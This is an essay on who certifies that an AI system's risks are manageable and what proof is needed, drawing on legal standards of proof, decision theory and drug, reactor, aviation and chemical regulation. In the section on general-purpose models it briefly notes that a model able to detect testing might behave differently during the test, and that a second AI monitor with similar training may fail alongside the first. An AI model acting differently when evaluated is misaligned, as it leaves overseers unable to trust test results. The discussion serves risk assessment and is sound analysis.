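# Who Decides That an AI System's Risks Are Manageable, and How Much Proof They Need

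## Burden of proof, standard of proof and the cost of error

Before a new medicine, aircraft or reactor can be put into public use, someone has to decide that its risks are acceptable. Most countries have long had laws that settle who decides and what evidence they need. For the most capable AI systems, the equivalent rules are a few years old at most, and people still disagree about what they should contain. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* said that powerful AI should be developed "only once we are confident" that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable. The phrase leaves open who "we" are, what would justify their confidence, and what developers may do until then.

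Courts face problems of the same shape every day, and lawyers' vocabulary helps to split this one into parts:

- Who must produce the evidence? The burden of proof is the rule that settles this, and the side that carries the burden loses if the evidence is inconclusive.
- What must that side show? "This will cause no harm" is a different claim from "the harm will stay below a stated limit", and hardly anyone can prove the first.
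- How strong must the evidence be? This is the standard of proof.
- Who judges whether the evidence is strong enough? A certifier, as used here, is any person or body whose judgement lets an activity go ahead. It may be a regulator, a court, an auditor or the company itself.
- What happens while nobody has proved anything? Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor, gives a pair of examples: nobody may drive until they pass a test, but everyone stays out of a mental hospital until the state makes its case for confining them (Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*).

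Who must prove a claim and how strong the proof must be can be decided separately. In Cooper v. Oklahoma (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the difficulty of finding out the truth might justify making a criminal defendant prove that he is unfit to stand trial, but held that it did not justify demanding especially strong proof from him.

### The legal standards

American courts mostly use three standards of proof. From weakest to strongest, they are preponderance of the evidence, clear and convincing evidence, and proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Preponderance governs most civil cases and requires a claim to be more likely true than not. Clear and convincing evidence applies in civil cases where more than money is at stake, such as fraud or deportation, and proof beyond a reasonable doubt applies in criminal trials. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* gives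 rough probabilities of above 0.5 for preponderance, about 0.75 to 0.8 for clear and convincing evidence, and about 0.95 for reasonable doubt. These figures are scholars' interpretations, and some courts have refused to define reasonable doubt at all. The difference between standards can still decide a case. O.J. Simpson was acquitted of murder in his criminal trial and then lost the civil suit that the victims' families brought.

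In Addington v. Texas (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court said that a standard of proof serves to "allocate the risk of error" between the two sides. Under the preponderance standard they share that risk about equally, while in a criminal trial society takes on nearly all of it, accepting that some guilty people will go free. Frank Addington, whom a Texas court had committed indefinitely to a mental hospital, argued that the state should have had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that he was ill and needed confinement. The justices required only clear and convincing evidence, partly because commitment depends on a prediction, whereas a criminal trial decides whether a person did a particular thing. The Court doubted that a state could ever prove beyond a reasonable doubt that someone was likely to be dangerous. Claims about the safety of something new are also predictions, and a standard of proof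 that nobody can meet would decide those cases in advance.

In Addington's case an unreachable standard would have favoured liberty, because the state carried the burden. Put the burden on the maker of a product and the same standard keeps the product off the market. The choice of who carries the burden therefore matters most when the standard is high. Suppose the evidence leaves an honest judge 60% sure that a product is safe. If the maker must prove safety beyond a reasonable doubt, the maker loses. If an objector must prove danger beyond a reasonable doubt, the objector loses, and would still lose if the judge were only 10% sure of the product's safety. With 0.95 as the figure for reasonable doubt, whoever carries the burden loses every case in which the probability of safety lies between 0.05 and 0.95. Under preponderance that wide band shrinks to an exact tie. (Strong versions of the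 precautionary principle, a family of rules for serious but uncertain harms, put the burden on the maker.)

Two phrases from American administrative law sound like additional standards of proof but are not. One is "substantial evidence", the test a court applies when it reviews an agency's findings of fact. The US Supreme Court's *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019) confirms that this test requires only "more than a mere scintilla" of evidence, enough that a reasonable mind might accept the conclusion. Michael Biestek, a former construction worker, had lost part of a disability claim after an expert testified that the economy held 240,000 jobs of one kind and 120,000 of another that he could do. She relied partly on private surveys and declined to hand them over. The Court held that her refusal did not automatically disqualify the testimony. The test determines how far a court defers to an agency,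 which may itself have used a much stricter standard. US drug law uses the same phrase for the proof of effectiveness that a manufacturer must supply, where it requires far more evidence.

The other phrase is "reasonable assurance", meaning high but not absolute confidence, which US nuclear regulators require before they license a reactor. (Auditors use it in a related sense.) Citizens' groups opposing a twenty-year licence renewal for the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey argued that it should mean 95% confidence that a corroded steel shell around the reactor would stay thick enough. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *In the Matter of AmerGen Energy Company, LLC* (2009) rejected that figure and every other percentage. The commissioners wrote that reasonable assurance rests on "sound technical judgment of the particulars of a case" and on compliance with the regulations. The plant's owner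 had to show that compliance by a preponderance of the evidence, which is the ordinary civil standard and much weaker than "reasonable assurance" sounds.

### Deriving the threshold from the costs of error

How high should the bar be? Decision theory gives a simple answer, and it starts from the two ways of being wrong. Let p be the probability that an activity is safe. Let D be the damage if it goes ahead and turns out to be unsafe, and let B be the benefit lost if someone stops it although it was safe. Going ahead has an expected cost of (1 − p) × D, and stopping has an expected cost of p × B. Going ahead is cheaper when

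(1 − p) × D < p × B, which rearranges to p > D / (D + B).

| Damage compared with lost benefit (D : B) | Go ahead if the probability of safety is above | Stop if the probability of harm is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 : 1 | about 0.91 | about 0.09 |
| 1000 : 1 | about 0.999 | about 0.001 |

Legal theorists use the same calculation for verdicts, replacing D with the conviction of an innocent person and B with the acquittal of a guilty one. Teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call it Kaplan's formula. The first row of the table is the preponderance standard, which makes sense if both errors are equally bad. The second row is close to criminal law. In *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, Günther (2026) gets a threshold of 10/11 for murder and connects the ratio to William Blackstone's remark that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for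 one innocent person to suffer.

The threshold of proof depends only on the ratio of potential harm to potential benefit, so higher stakes alone do not justify a higher threshold. Kaplow points out that multiplying both by the same factor leaves the threshold unchanged. A more powerful system that could do ten times the damage and ten times the good would therefore need no stronger proof. The Future of Life Institute asked for confidence that would grow with the size of a system's potential effects, but justifying this requires showing that the damage grows faster than the benefit. That may well hold for a technology whose worst outcome is permanent, but it needs its own argument.

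The formula also needs someone to supply D and B, and people are bad at this. According to *Decision Theory Reasonable Doubt and Utility Erroneous Acquittals*, jurors give quite different figures for reasonable doubt depending on whether a researcher asks how certain they need to be or asks them to put values on the four possible outcomes of a trial. The explanation it offers is that jurors have no clear view of which mistake is worse. At the bottom of the table the trouble is with p instead. A ratio of 1000:1 requires a certifier to tell a 99.8% probability of safety from a 99.95% one, and I doubt—

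to use the words an honest certifier might choose—that anyone's unaided judgement is so fine. Claims at that level have to rest on something firmer, such as a long operating record or a wide engineering margin.

### What the formula leaves out

The calculation allows only two choices, going ahead or stopping, but most real decision-makers can also wait and learn more. If D is 10, B is 1 and the probability of safety is 95%, that probability exceeds the 0.91 threshold, so the activity goes ahead with an expected loss of 0.5. Suppose six months of testing would settle the question at a total loss of 0.2, mostly from delay. Testing first is then better than either going ahead (0.5) or stopping (0.95). It would not be better if the tests took ten years and the resulting loss exceeded 0.5, or if only real use could produce the evidence.

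Waiting is useful only while the decision can still change. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted less than proof beyond a reasonable doubt for Addington's commitment partly because medical reviews and the concern of family and friends would give "continuous opportunities for an erroneous commitment to be corrected". A developer can switch off an AI model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one whose files others have downloaded. Using a larger D for the second model would account for the size of the harm, but not for the fact that an irreversible mistake also makes later evidence useless.

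D and B are also totals, so the formula doesn't account for who bears the damage and who gets the benefit. Suppose the true ratio is 10:1, but the company making the decision would bear only a tenth of the damage and collect all of the benefit. The company's own ratio is then 1:1, and it will go ahead at anything over 50%. This is a large part of the case for an outside certifier, and it holds even if the company acts in good faith. Even a decision based on correct totals can be unfair to the people who lose by it. The Court thought it wrong to ask Addington to "share equally with society the risk of error" when he stood to lose much more than the state did.

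The last gap is the probability itself. Two people can agree on the costs and on all the evidence and still disagree about p, because they started with different estimates. Suppose a set of test results is 20 times as likely if a system is safe as if it is not. Someone who began at 50% should now be about 95% sure that the system is safe, and someone who began at 10% should be about 69% sure. With a threshold of 0.91, the first approves and the second refuses. The choice of starting point is already contentious in courts. Günther discusses a proposal to take it from the record of similar cases, which raises the question of which cases count as similar. Kaplow argues that decisions about future conduct cannot avoid the problem, just as a doctor cannot interpret a test result without knowing how common the disease is. A new technology may have no record to start from, and I see no formula that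 solves this for a certifier who must choose between two honest experts.

### How a standard changes behaviour beforehand

The discussion so far has assumed that the product is already before the certifier. Kaplow's main argument is that a proof threshold also affects what comes before the certifier. In lawsuits about past conduct, a lower threshold for liability deters a larger number of harmful acts, but it also discourages harmless ones, because people who do nothing wrong still fear a mistaken verdict. The best threshold depends on the size of those two effects and has almost nothing to do with whether the particular defendant is more likely than not to be liable. Weak evidence should be enough when an act does extreme damage, is easy to deter and resembles few harmless acts.

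Licences and drug approvals work differently, because they control what happens next. Kaplow thinks these decisions should be made the way a doctor chooses a treatment, by weighing the size of the harms and benefits as well as their likelihood. An examiner should require stronger evidence to license someone to drive hazardous chemicals than to license an ordinary motorist. This is close to the D / (D + B) rule. But many approvals are what he calls mixed cases. A drug company decides whether to fund research years before it applies, knowing roughly what the regulator will demand, so the best threshold reflects a weighted average of both calculations.

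A strict standard of proof can discourage people from trying to develop both useful and dangerous products, and records of approvals and refusals will not show either effect. It also affects how much evidence applicants gather. *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior* identifies what to measure, but Kaplow says in it that the data needed to set actual thresholds are not readily available. He also gives the example of companies, which face the same problem as governments when they decide on product launches.

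### The level of risk and confidence in it

In the formula, "safe" means that the harm will not happen, so one probability is enough. Certifiers more often ask whether a risk is below some limit, and the answer needs two numbers. In the statement "we are 90% sure that the risk is below one in a million", one in a million is the level of risk, and 90% is the confidence that the risk is that low. Either number can be impressive while the other is not. For example, an assessor might be 99.9% sure that the chance of disaster is below one in ten, but that limit is too high to be reassuring.

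When confidence in an analysis is low, the overall risk can also be much higher than the estimate. Suppose that in the remaining 10% of cases, where the assessor's analysis is wrong, the true risk is one in a hundred. The overall chance of harm is then about 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand, which is a thousand times the figure in the statement. Checking whether the analysis is wrong would help far more than further work to bring the estimate down from one in a million to one in a billion, which would change the overall chance by almost nothing.

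Oyster Creek shows how unevenly a regulator can treat a safety limit and how sure people must be that it is met. The limit was exact. Engineers had calculated that the corroded region of the shell could bear twice the stress of a postulated accident if it was uniformly 0.736 inches thick. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declined to give a number for how sure anyone had to be that the metal was that thick and would stay so between inspections.

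Most public statements about AI risk attach no percentage to "confident" and set no limit on what counts as "manageable". The 2023 letter also included a demand for protocols that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and its footnote cites as legal precedent an international principle that AI should not pose an "unreasonable safety risk". The first phrase is about the strength of the proof, while the second is about the amount of danger. A developer could prove beyond a reasonable doubt that its model had a one in fifty chance of causing a catastrophe, a risk that few people would accept.

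## Proof of safety before use for drugs, reactors and aircraft, 1938 to 1993

In 1938 the United States began to require drug companies to show that a new medicine was safe before they sold it. Similar rules apply to nuclear reactors and airliners. In all three industries the maker must prove safety and a state body certifies the product, but the kind of proof differs. Drug regulators want experiments on patients, nuclear regulators mostly want compliance with engineering rules, and aviation regulators set a numerical target so strict that no test could confirm it.

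### Controlled trials for drugs

Before 1938 the government had to prove that a medicine's label was false and, from 1912, that the seller intended fraud. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) describes the case of Lee Barlett, a former shirt salesman who sold an extract of horsetail weed as a treatment for diabetes. Government lawyers produced the death certificates of diabetics who had taken it, but the jury found in his favour.

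After 107 people died from a poisonous ingredient in a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, a 1938 act required companies to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and show that a drug was safe. But a company could start selling the drug 60 days after filing unless the FDA objected, according to American Nurse's *FDA marks 50 years of Kefauver-Harris amendment*. Thalidomide, a sleeping pill linked to the birth of thousands of malformed babies in Western Europe, exposed the weakness of that default. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had refused to approve it, but the FDA counts 17 affected births in the United States, where companies routinely sent new drugs to doctors to try on patients.

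Under the U.S. *Drug Amendments of 1962*, a new drug may not be sold until the government actively approves it. Officials must refuse approval if they have too little information to decide, or if the company's tests "do not show that such drug is safe". The company must also supply "substantial evidence" that the drug works, which in drug law means "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. This is typically a trial that randomly assigns patients to the drug or a placebo, without telling them or their doctors which they are getting.

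According to the FDA, the act was usually read as requiring a company to run two such trials. By convention, a trial succeeds if a drug with no effect would produce a result that good at most 2.5% of the time. Held's *Beyond the Two-Trials Rule* (2023) shows that a useless drug passes two independent trials with a probability of 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625, or about 6 in 10,000. If the drug has a real effect in only one of the trials, the probability of passing both can be as high as 2.5%. The calculation assumes independence, but two copies of the same trial share any flaw in its design. FDA's draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) therefore treats two different trials as potentially more persuasive than two identical ones.

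A useless drug has about a six in 10,000 chance of passing two trials, but the share of approved drugs that are useless also depends on how many of the drugs entering trials work. If 100 out of every 1,000 work, and each trial detects a working drug 80% of the time, requiring one trial would let through 80 good drugs and about 22 useless ones. Requiring two would let through 64 good drugs and, on average, about half a useless one. The second trial would prevent nearly all the false approvals, but patients would lose 16 drugs that work.

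Whether this is a good trade depends on the disease. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) looked for the rate of false approvals that minimises expected harm to patients, the same kind of calculation as the D / (D + B) rule. That rate was between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, roughly ten times the conventional 2.5%, and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer, which is stricter than the convention.

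Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) explain the method in detail in an earlier version of the paper with the same title. They rate harms from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). They set the harm to each patient from approving a useless drug at 0.07, an estimate of the average harm from the side effects of medical treatment. For rejecting a drug that works, the harm to each patient is the severity of the disease, which they estimate from national figures for deaths and disability.

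| Disease | Severity | Best rate of false approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

Once a disease has more than about 200,000 patients, adding more hardly changes the best rate, as Kaplow's point about scaling up both losses would suggest. The ranking of diseases is probably more reliable than the percentages. The calculation assumes that every drug has the same side effects and that, before the trial, each has a 50% chance of being effective. A lower starting chance would make the best rate stricter in every row.

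The FDA's draft guidance partly follows this reasoning. It allows a looser error rate in some cases, depending on how severe and rare the disease is and whether other treatments exist, and a stricter one where earlier evidence for the drug is weak, but it gives no figures for particular diseases. The agency has also stopped asking for two trials by default. Prasad and Makary (2026), two senior FDA officials, announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that one trial plus confirmatory evidence, an option since 1997, would normally be enough. They argue that companies now understand how their drugs work and seldom test inert substances. If half of all candidates worked, instead of the tenth assumed above, about 3% of the drugs that passed a single trial would be useless, compared with 22%. The case for one trial therefore depends on how good the other evidence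 is. Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former FDA officials had concerns about how the agency developed and announced the policy.

### Engineering rules and risk estimates for reactors

US law allows a nuclear plant to operate only if it gives "adequate protection" to public health and safety, and the regulator must have reasonable assurance that it does. Neither standard originally had a number attached. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its predecessor generally treated compliance with their rules as enough to show both. The rules listed accidents that a plant had to withstand, such as a break in the largest pipe carrying cooling water. Designers had to show, using cautious assumptions, that the safety systems would cope even if one component failed at the same time.

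This approach provides little information about accidents that are not on the list. Probabilistic risk assessment tries to cover them. Analysts start with each thing that might go wrong, trace the failures that could follow, and multiply the probabilities along each path. If a pipe leaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency pumps fail once in 100 attempts, that path leads to a damaged core about once in 100,000 years. Analysts then add up all the paths to estimate how often core damage would occur at the plant.

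A US government study led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen estimated in 1975 that the chance of a core melting was about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Reviewers concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, a stuck valve and a series of operator errors led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident was good evidence for the study's method, though not for its one-in-20,000 figure. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break that the rules focused on.

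In 1986 the commission adopted numerical safety goals. For someone living near a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents, and a similar limit applies to cancer. Americans' ordinary risk of accidental death was about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the first goal comes to about 5 in 10 million a year. The goals have mainly been used to decide which rules to tighten. They did not replace the reasonable assurance standard, and an applicant does not have to prove that a plant meets them to get a licence. In 1988 the commission also asked plant owners to search their plants for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident.

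### One in a billion flight hours

Aviation relies more heavily on a numerical target. Regulators want each "catastrophic failure condition" on an airliner, meaning a fault that would prevent safe flight and landing, to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. They based this on past experience, in which airliners had about one serious accident per million hours. About a tenth of those accidents, or one per ten million hours, came from failures in the aircraft's systems. Dividing that rate among an assumed hundred possible catastrophic faults gives one in a billion for each. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fault would have about a 10% chance of occurring at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

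Manufacturers show that they meet the target by calculating how often a dangerous combination of part failures should occur, using failure rates from tests and service records. If three control channels each fail once in 1,000 hours, and they fail independently, all three would fail in the same hour once in a billion hours. If 1% of the failures in one channel also disable the other two, all three would fail together about once in 100,000 hours. A single failure disabled all three hydraulic systems of a DC-10 in 1989, when its tail engine broke apart over Iowa and the debris cut them.

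A good deal of certification is therefore an argument about design and process. Engineers have to show that they have kept the backup systems apart, left wide margins and controlled how they built and changed the aircraft. (In the United States, the manufacturer's own employees do much of this checking on the regulator's behalf.)

### How much testing a rare failure needs

Why not just fly the aircraft until the record proves the point? Suppose that each hour, or each trial of any kind, has a probability p of failure. The chance of n trials with no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, the test has to be long enough that a system with rate p would get through it less than 5% of the time:

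(1 − p)ⁿ < 0.05, which for small p means that n must be at least about 3/p.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Experience needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| A side effect strikes fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients | 3,000 patients |
| A shutdown system fails less than once in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands |
| A core is damaged less than once in 10,000 reactor-years | 30,000 reactor-years |
| A catastrophic fault occurs less than once in a billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

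A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,300 hours a year, would take about 900 years to collect 3 billion hours. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. Drug trials face the same limit at a much lower level of safety. A trial of 3,000 people could easily miss a side effect that affects one person in 2,000, and if ten million people then took the drug, about 5,000 would suffer it. The 1962 law therefore made companies keep reporting on a drug after approval and gave the government power to withdraw it.

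Littlewood and Strigini reach much the same conclusion by a different method. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it even odds of lasting another 1,000. For someone to give it even odds of lasting a million hours after the same test, they must already have more or less believed that it would last that long.

### Software and the limits of indirect evidence

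For most machines, engineers can justify some of that prior belief because they understand the physics, build parts stronger than necessary, and change proven designs a little at a time. Littlewood and Strigini argue that all of this works less well for software. Software has no close equivalent of spare strength, because a program that handles one input correctly may fail on a very similar one, whereas a bridge that holds 40 tonnes will also hold 39.

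They considered several other kinds of evidence, and none came close to supporting one in a billion:

- Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns. In one command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.
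- A good track record helps only a little. If a development method has succeeded in all ten of its previous projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance of success in the eleventh is 11/12, or about 92%.
- Several teams can write the same program separately, so that one version covers for another. The versions still tend to fail together, because some inputs are difficult for everyone.
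- A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong.

Combining these sources gives more confidence than any one of them, but Littlewood and Strigini thought the improvement modest. They concluded that nobody had a way to show such extreme reliability in a system that depends on complex software. Engineers might achieve it, but they would know only after very extensive use of the product. The Bell telephone switches in the United States, for example, reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

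By then airliners relied on software to fly. The one-in-a-billion requirement, as usually stated, left out software faults, and the industry's certification guidelines set no failure rate for software because no method of estimating one was reliable enough. The guidelines asked instead for good practice and documentation, which Littlewood and Strigini considered far short of the assurance needed. According to *Design for Validation*, the British Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320 even though the authority's head of avionics, Brian Perry, admitted limits to how fully it could verify the software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, still acknowledged in 2010 that testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

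Another option is to depend less on the software. Under British nuclear guidelines, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed better protection had to get it from separate systems. A test of 30,000 demands without a failure is feasible, although the demands have to resemble those the system will face in a real emergency.

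### Whether a general-purpose AI model meets the same conditions

In 2026 some people called for governments to approve AI models the way they approve drugs, and others wanted models certified the way aircraft are. Drug approval and aircraft certification became workable under conditions that general-purpose models only partly meet.

One condition is a defined use. The FDA judges a drug under the conditions on its label, and an airliner has limits on its weight, speed and altitude. People use a general-purpose model for whatever they can get it to do, from homework to running other software, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that nobody can predict a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another. The contrast isn't perfect, because doctors can prescribe drugs for uses that are not on the label, but a pill still has a limited number of uses. A company that uses a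 model for one narrow job, such as sorting insurance claims, could meet the condition for that job, but the developer that releases the model to everyone does not.

Regulators also knew much about how these products fail from physics, toxicology and earlier accidents. AI developers know many of the ways a model can fail, such as inventing facts or helping with a cyberattack, and can test for each, but nobody has good grounds for thinking the list is complete. The 3/p rule also assumes that failures occur at random and that testing resembles real use. Someone who wants to misuse a model searches for inputs that make it fail and then repeats them, so a million harmless conversations are weak evidence that the model will withstand a determined attacker. A model that could detect that it was being tested might also behave differently during the test.

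Accumulated records provide better evidence for AI models, at least about minor failures. If a service handles a billion requests a day and has no failures for three days, the 3/p rule would support a failure rate below one in a billion per request, provided that somebody would have noticed a failure. At that volume, a rate of one in a billion would still mean about one failure a day. The record is much less useful for catastrophes because it builds up only after release, when one failure is already too many. It may also become outdated quickly. Aircraft makers keep changes small partly so that the old record still counts, whereas AI developers replace their leading models every few months, and the new abilities that cause most concern have no record.

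The British nuclear rule for software may be easier to apply to AI than drug trials or the aviation target. A certifier would assume that the model fails fairly often and ask what other safeguards would prevent a failure from causing a disaster. Those safeguards would have to work when the model fails. A second AI model that checks the first may not qualify if the two have similar training, because the same difficult inputs could cause both to fail, as happened with programs written by separate teams.

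## Chemicals and the precautionary principle, 1976 to 2016

Makers of drugs, reactors and aircraft had to prove their products safe before anyone used them, but for most of the twentieth century, makers of industrial chemicals could sell a substance until a regulator showed that it was dangerous. From the 1970s, courts and legislatures shifted the burden of proof back and forth, and in one American case the same court reached opposite results on the same evidence.

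### Regulators who had to prove harm

Benzene is a solvent and an ingredient of petrol, and workers who breathe a lot of it are more likely to get leukaemia. In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the legal limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It had little evidence about the danger at 10 parts per million, because the known cases came from higher exposures, so it relied on a general policy for anything that causes cancer. Under that policy, OSHA assumed that no amount was safe unless somebody clearly proved otherwise, and set the limit as low as the industry could manage. This put the burden of proof on the industry, and OSHA thought that nobody could prove a safe level.

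The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the new limit in 1980 by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the leading opinion, but only two other justices joined the part on the burden of proof. In his view, the law allowed OSHA to act only against a "significant" risk, and OSHA had to show that such a risk was "at least more likely than not". This is the preponderance standard applied to a claim about the level of risk. Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol fumes might well be. He left the agency to judge risks between these two, which differ by a factor of a million.

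An industry witness had estimated that existing exposures would kill at most two workers in 30,000 every six years. That is about one death per 2,000 workers over a 45-year career, half the risk in Stevens's second example. OSHA could have argued that this risk was significant. Instead it rejected the estimate, said that nobody could quantify the benefits precisely, and claimed a duty to choose the most protective limit. OSHA lost because it never made a finding of significant risk, and Stevens expressed no opinion on whether the evidence would have supported one.

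OSHA had to make the case itself, but it did not need anything close to scientific certainty to meet the requirement. It could use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. For example, it could assume that risk falls in proportion to the dose, even though small doses could turn out to be harmless.

Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, accused Stevens of ignoring the plain meaning of the law. Legal Planet's *Climate Change Versus the Benzene Case* (2009) argues that a demand for numbers forces agencies to choose between doing nothing and pretending to be more certain than they are. That argument seems partly right. Stevens wrote that OSHA had no duty to calculate an exact probability, but an agency that offers no number will struggle to show that a risk is significant. The ruling led to better evidence,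 as OSHA eventually estimated the risk, but workers waited nine years for the 1 part per million limit, which OSHA adopted in 1987.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had much stronger evidence against asbestos. It began work on a rule in 1979, reviewed more than a hundred studies, and in 1989 banned almost all asbestos products in stages. It estimated that the ban would save between 148 and 202 lives at a cost of $450 million to $800 million, or roughly $2 million to $5 million per life. In 1991 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit struck down most of the ban, although it accepted that asbestos causes lung cancer and other diseases.

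The EPA lost because it had to prove that milder rules would be inadequate, as well as that asbestos was dangerous. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required it to use the "least burdensome" rule that would give adequate protection. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, Judge Jerry Smith (1991) took this to mean that the agency must start with the mildest option, estimate its costs and benefits, and work upwards, showing at each step that the option would leave too much risk. The EPA had compared only a world with no new rule and a world with no asbestos.

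Smith also criticised the EPA for counting lives saved only up to 2000 and treating all later ones as an unquantified extra. By the agency's own figures, banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives at $43 million to $76 million each. Counting over a longer period might have helped the agency's case, since a twenty-year-old starting work at the time would still be at risk more than thirty years after the count stopped. Smith's other main complaint was that the EPA had refused to assess the likely substitutes, some of which also cause cancer, so nobody could be sure that the ban would make workers safer.

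In both cases the courts reviewed the agency's findings for "substantial evidence", the test that was so lenient in Michael Biestek's disability case. Smith, quoting an earlier ruling, called it "a considerable burden on the agency". Rothschild (2024) writes that people long considered the chemicals act a dead letter after the asbestos ruling, and that the EPA stopped trying to ban substances under it. The agency had spent a decade on a well-known carcinogen and lost, so it had little reason to expect success against a chemical it knew less about.

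### Acting on suggestive evidence

A different law gave the EPA much more freedom to regulate lead. Refiners had added lead to petrol since 1923 to improve engine performance, and by the 1970s cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air. Nobody disputed that large amounts of lead are poisonous, but it was hard to tell whether lead from exhausts was harming anyone. The effects might take a lifetime to appear. Everyone breathed in some lead, so researchers had no unexposed group for comparison. People also absorbed lead from food and old paint, which has the same effects once in the blood as lead from exhausts. Researchers could not ethically test the effects by giving people large doses.

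The Clean Air Act let the EPA restrict any fuel additive that "will endanger" public health. In 1973 the agency ordered refiners to reduce lead in gasoline over five years to an average of half a gram per gallon. Manufacturers sued, arguing that the EPA had to prove actual harm, or at least probable harm, from exhaust lead alone. In December 1974 a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington agreed and set the rules aside, with one judge dissenting. The full court then reheard the case and upheld the rules by five votes to four. The judges had the same evidence both times but disagreed about what the EPA had to prove.

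In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit reasoned that people can be in danger without being harmed, so a significant risk was enough to justify regulation. It treated danger as a combination of probability and severity, so a small chance of great harm can count as much as a large chance of lesser harm. Under the D / (D + B) rule, too, the greater the possible damage, the smaller the chance of harm that justifies stopping.

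The D.C. Circuit held that many studies could together support a rule even if the result of each was "inconclusive but suggestive". It did not demand "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect", but it ruled out "hunches or wild guesses". For example, suppose that five studies each give a result that is twice as likely if exhaust lead is harmful as if it is not. Someone who began 50% sure that it is harmful should be 67% sure after one study and 97% sure after all five, provided the studies don't share a flaw.

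The court also let the EPA count lead from exhaust together with lead from other sources. In its example, food gives a person 30 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood and air gives another 30. Neither amount is dangerous alone, but the total of 60 is.

This decision is closer to the benzene decision than it looks, because neither court required harm to be probable, and the EPA had made the finding of "significant risk" that OSHA never made. The courts differed on how to treat doubts about the size of the risk. The judges in the lead case accepted the agency's assessment as long as it was rational, whereas Stevens wanted evidence that a significant risk was more likely than not.

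### Moving the burden to the maker

In 2006 the European Union adopted REACH, a regulation that covers both new chemicals and those already on sale. Under Article 5, *No data, no market*, companies may not make or sell a substance in the EU until they have completed any required registration. To register a substance, a company files data on its properties and hazards.

A large share of the files produced under the regulation had gaps. By the end of 2013 the European Chemicals Agency had checked more than 1,000 files and found 69% of them deficient on at least one point, its director of evaluation wrote in BfR's *Data Availability in REACH Registrations*. According to Citeline's *ECHA Report* (2017), 168 of the agency's 183 new checks in 2016 led to requests for more data.

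These figures make the data look worse than they are. The agency did not choose most of the earlier files at random, and a single gap is enough to fail a file. If a file has eight entries and each has a 90% chance of being adequate, the whole file has only a 43% chance of passing. Umweltbundesamt's *REACH Compliance* (2020), from Germany's environment agency, gives results for individual entries. On average, 45% of entries complied, 24% did not, and the project could not settle the other 31%. An earlier German screening, BMUV's *REACH Compliance*, helps explain why so many were hard to settle. It found that companies often used data from similar substances or argued that a test was unnecessary.

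Registration is also much weaker than approval. Campaigners quoted in Food Packaging Forum's *Many REACH registrations non-compliant* called for an end to automatic registration of deficient files. Putting the burden of proof on the maker achieves less if nobody checks the evidence before sales begin.

In the United States, the 1976 act required a company to notify the EPA 90 days before making any new chemical. The company could go ahead if the agency did nothing. Since a 2016 reform, the EPA must make a formal finding about the chemical's risk before production can begin. The reform also removed the "least burdensome" requirement that had defeated the asbestos ban.

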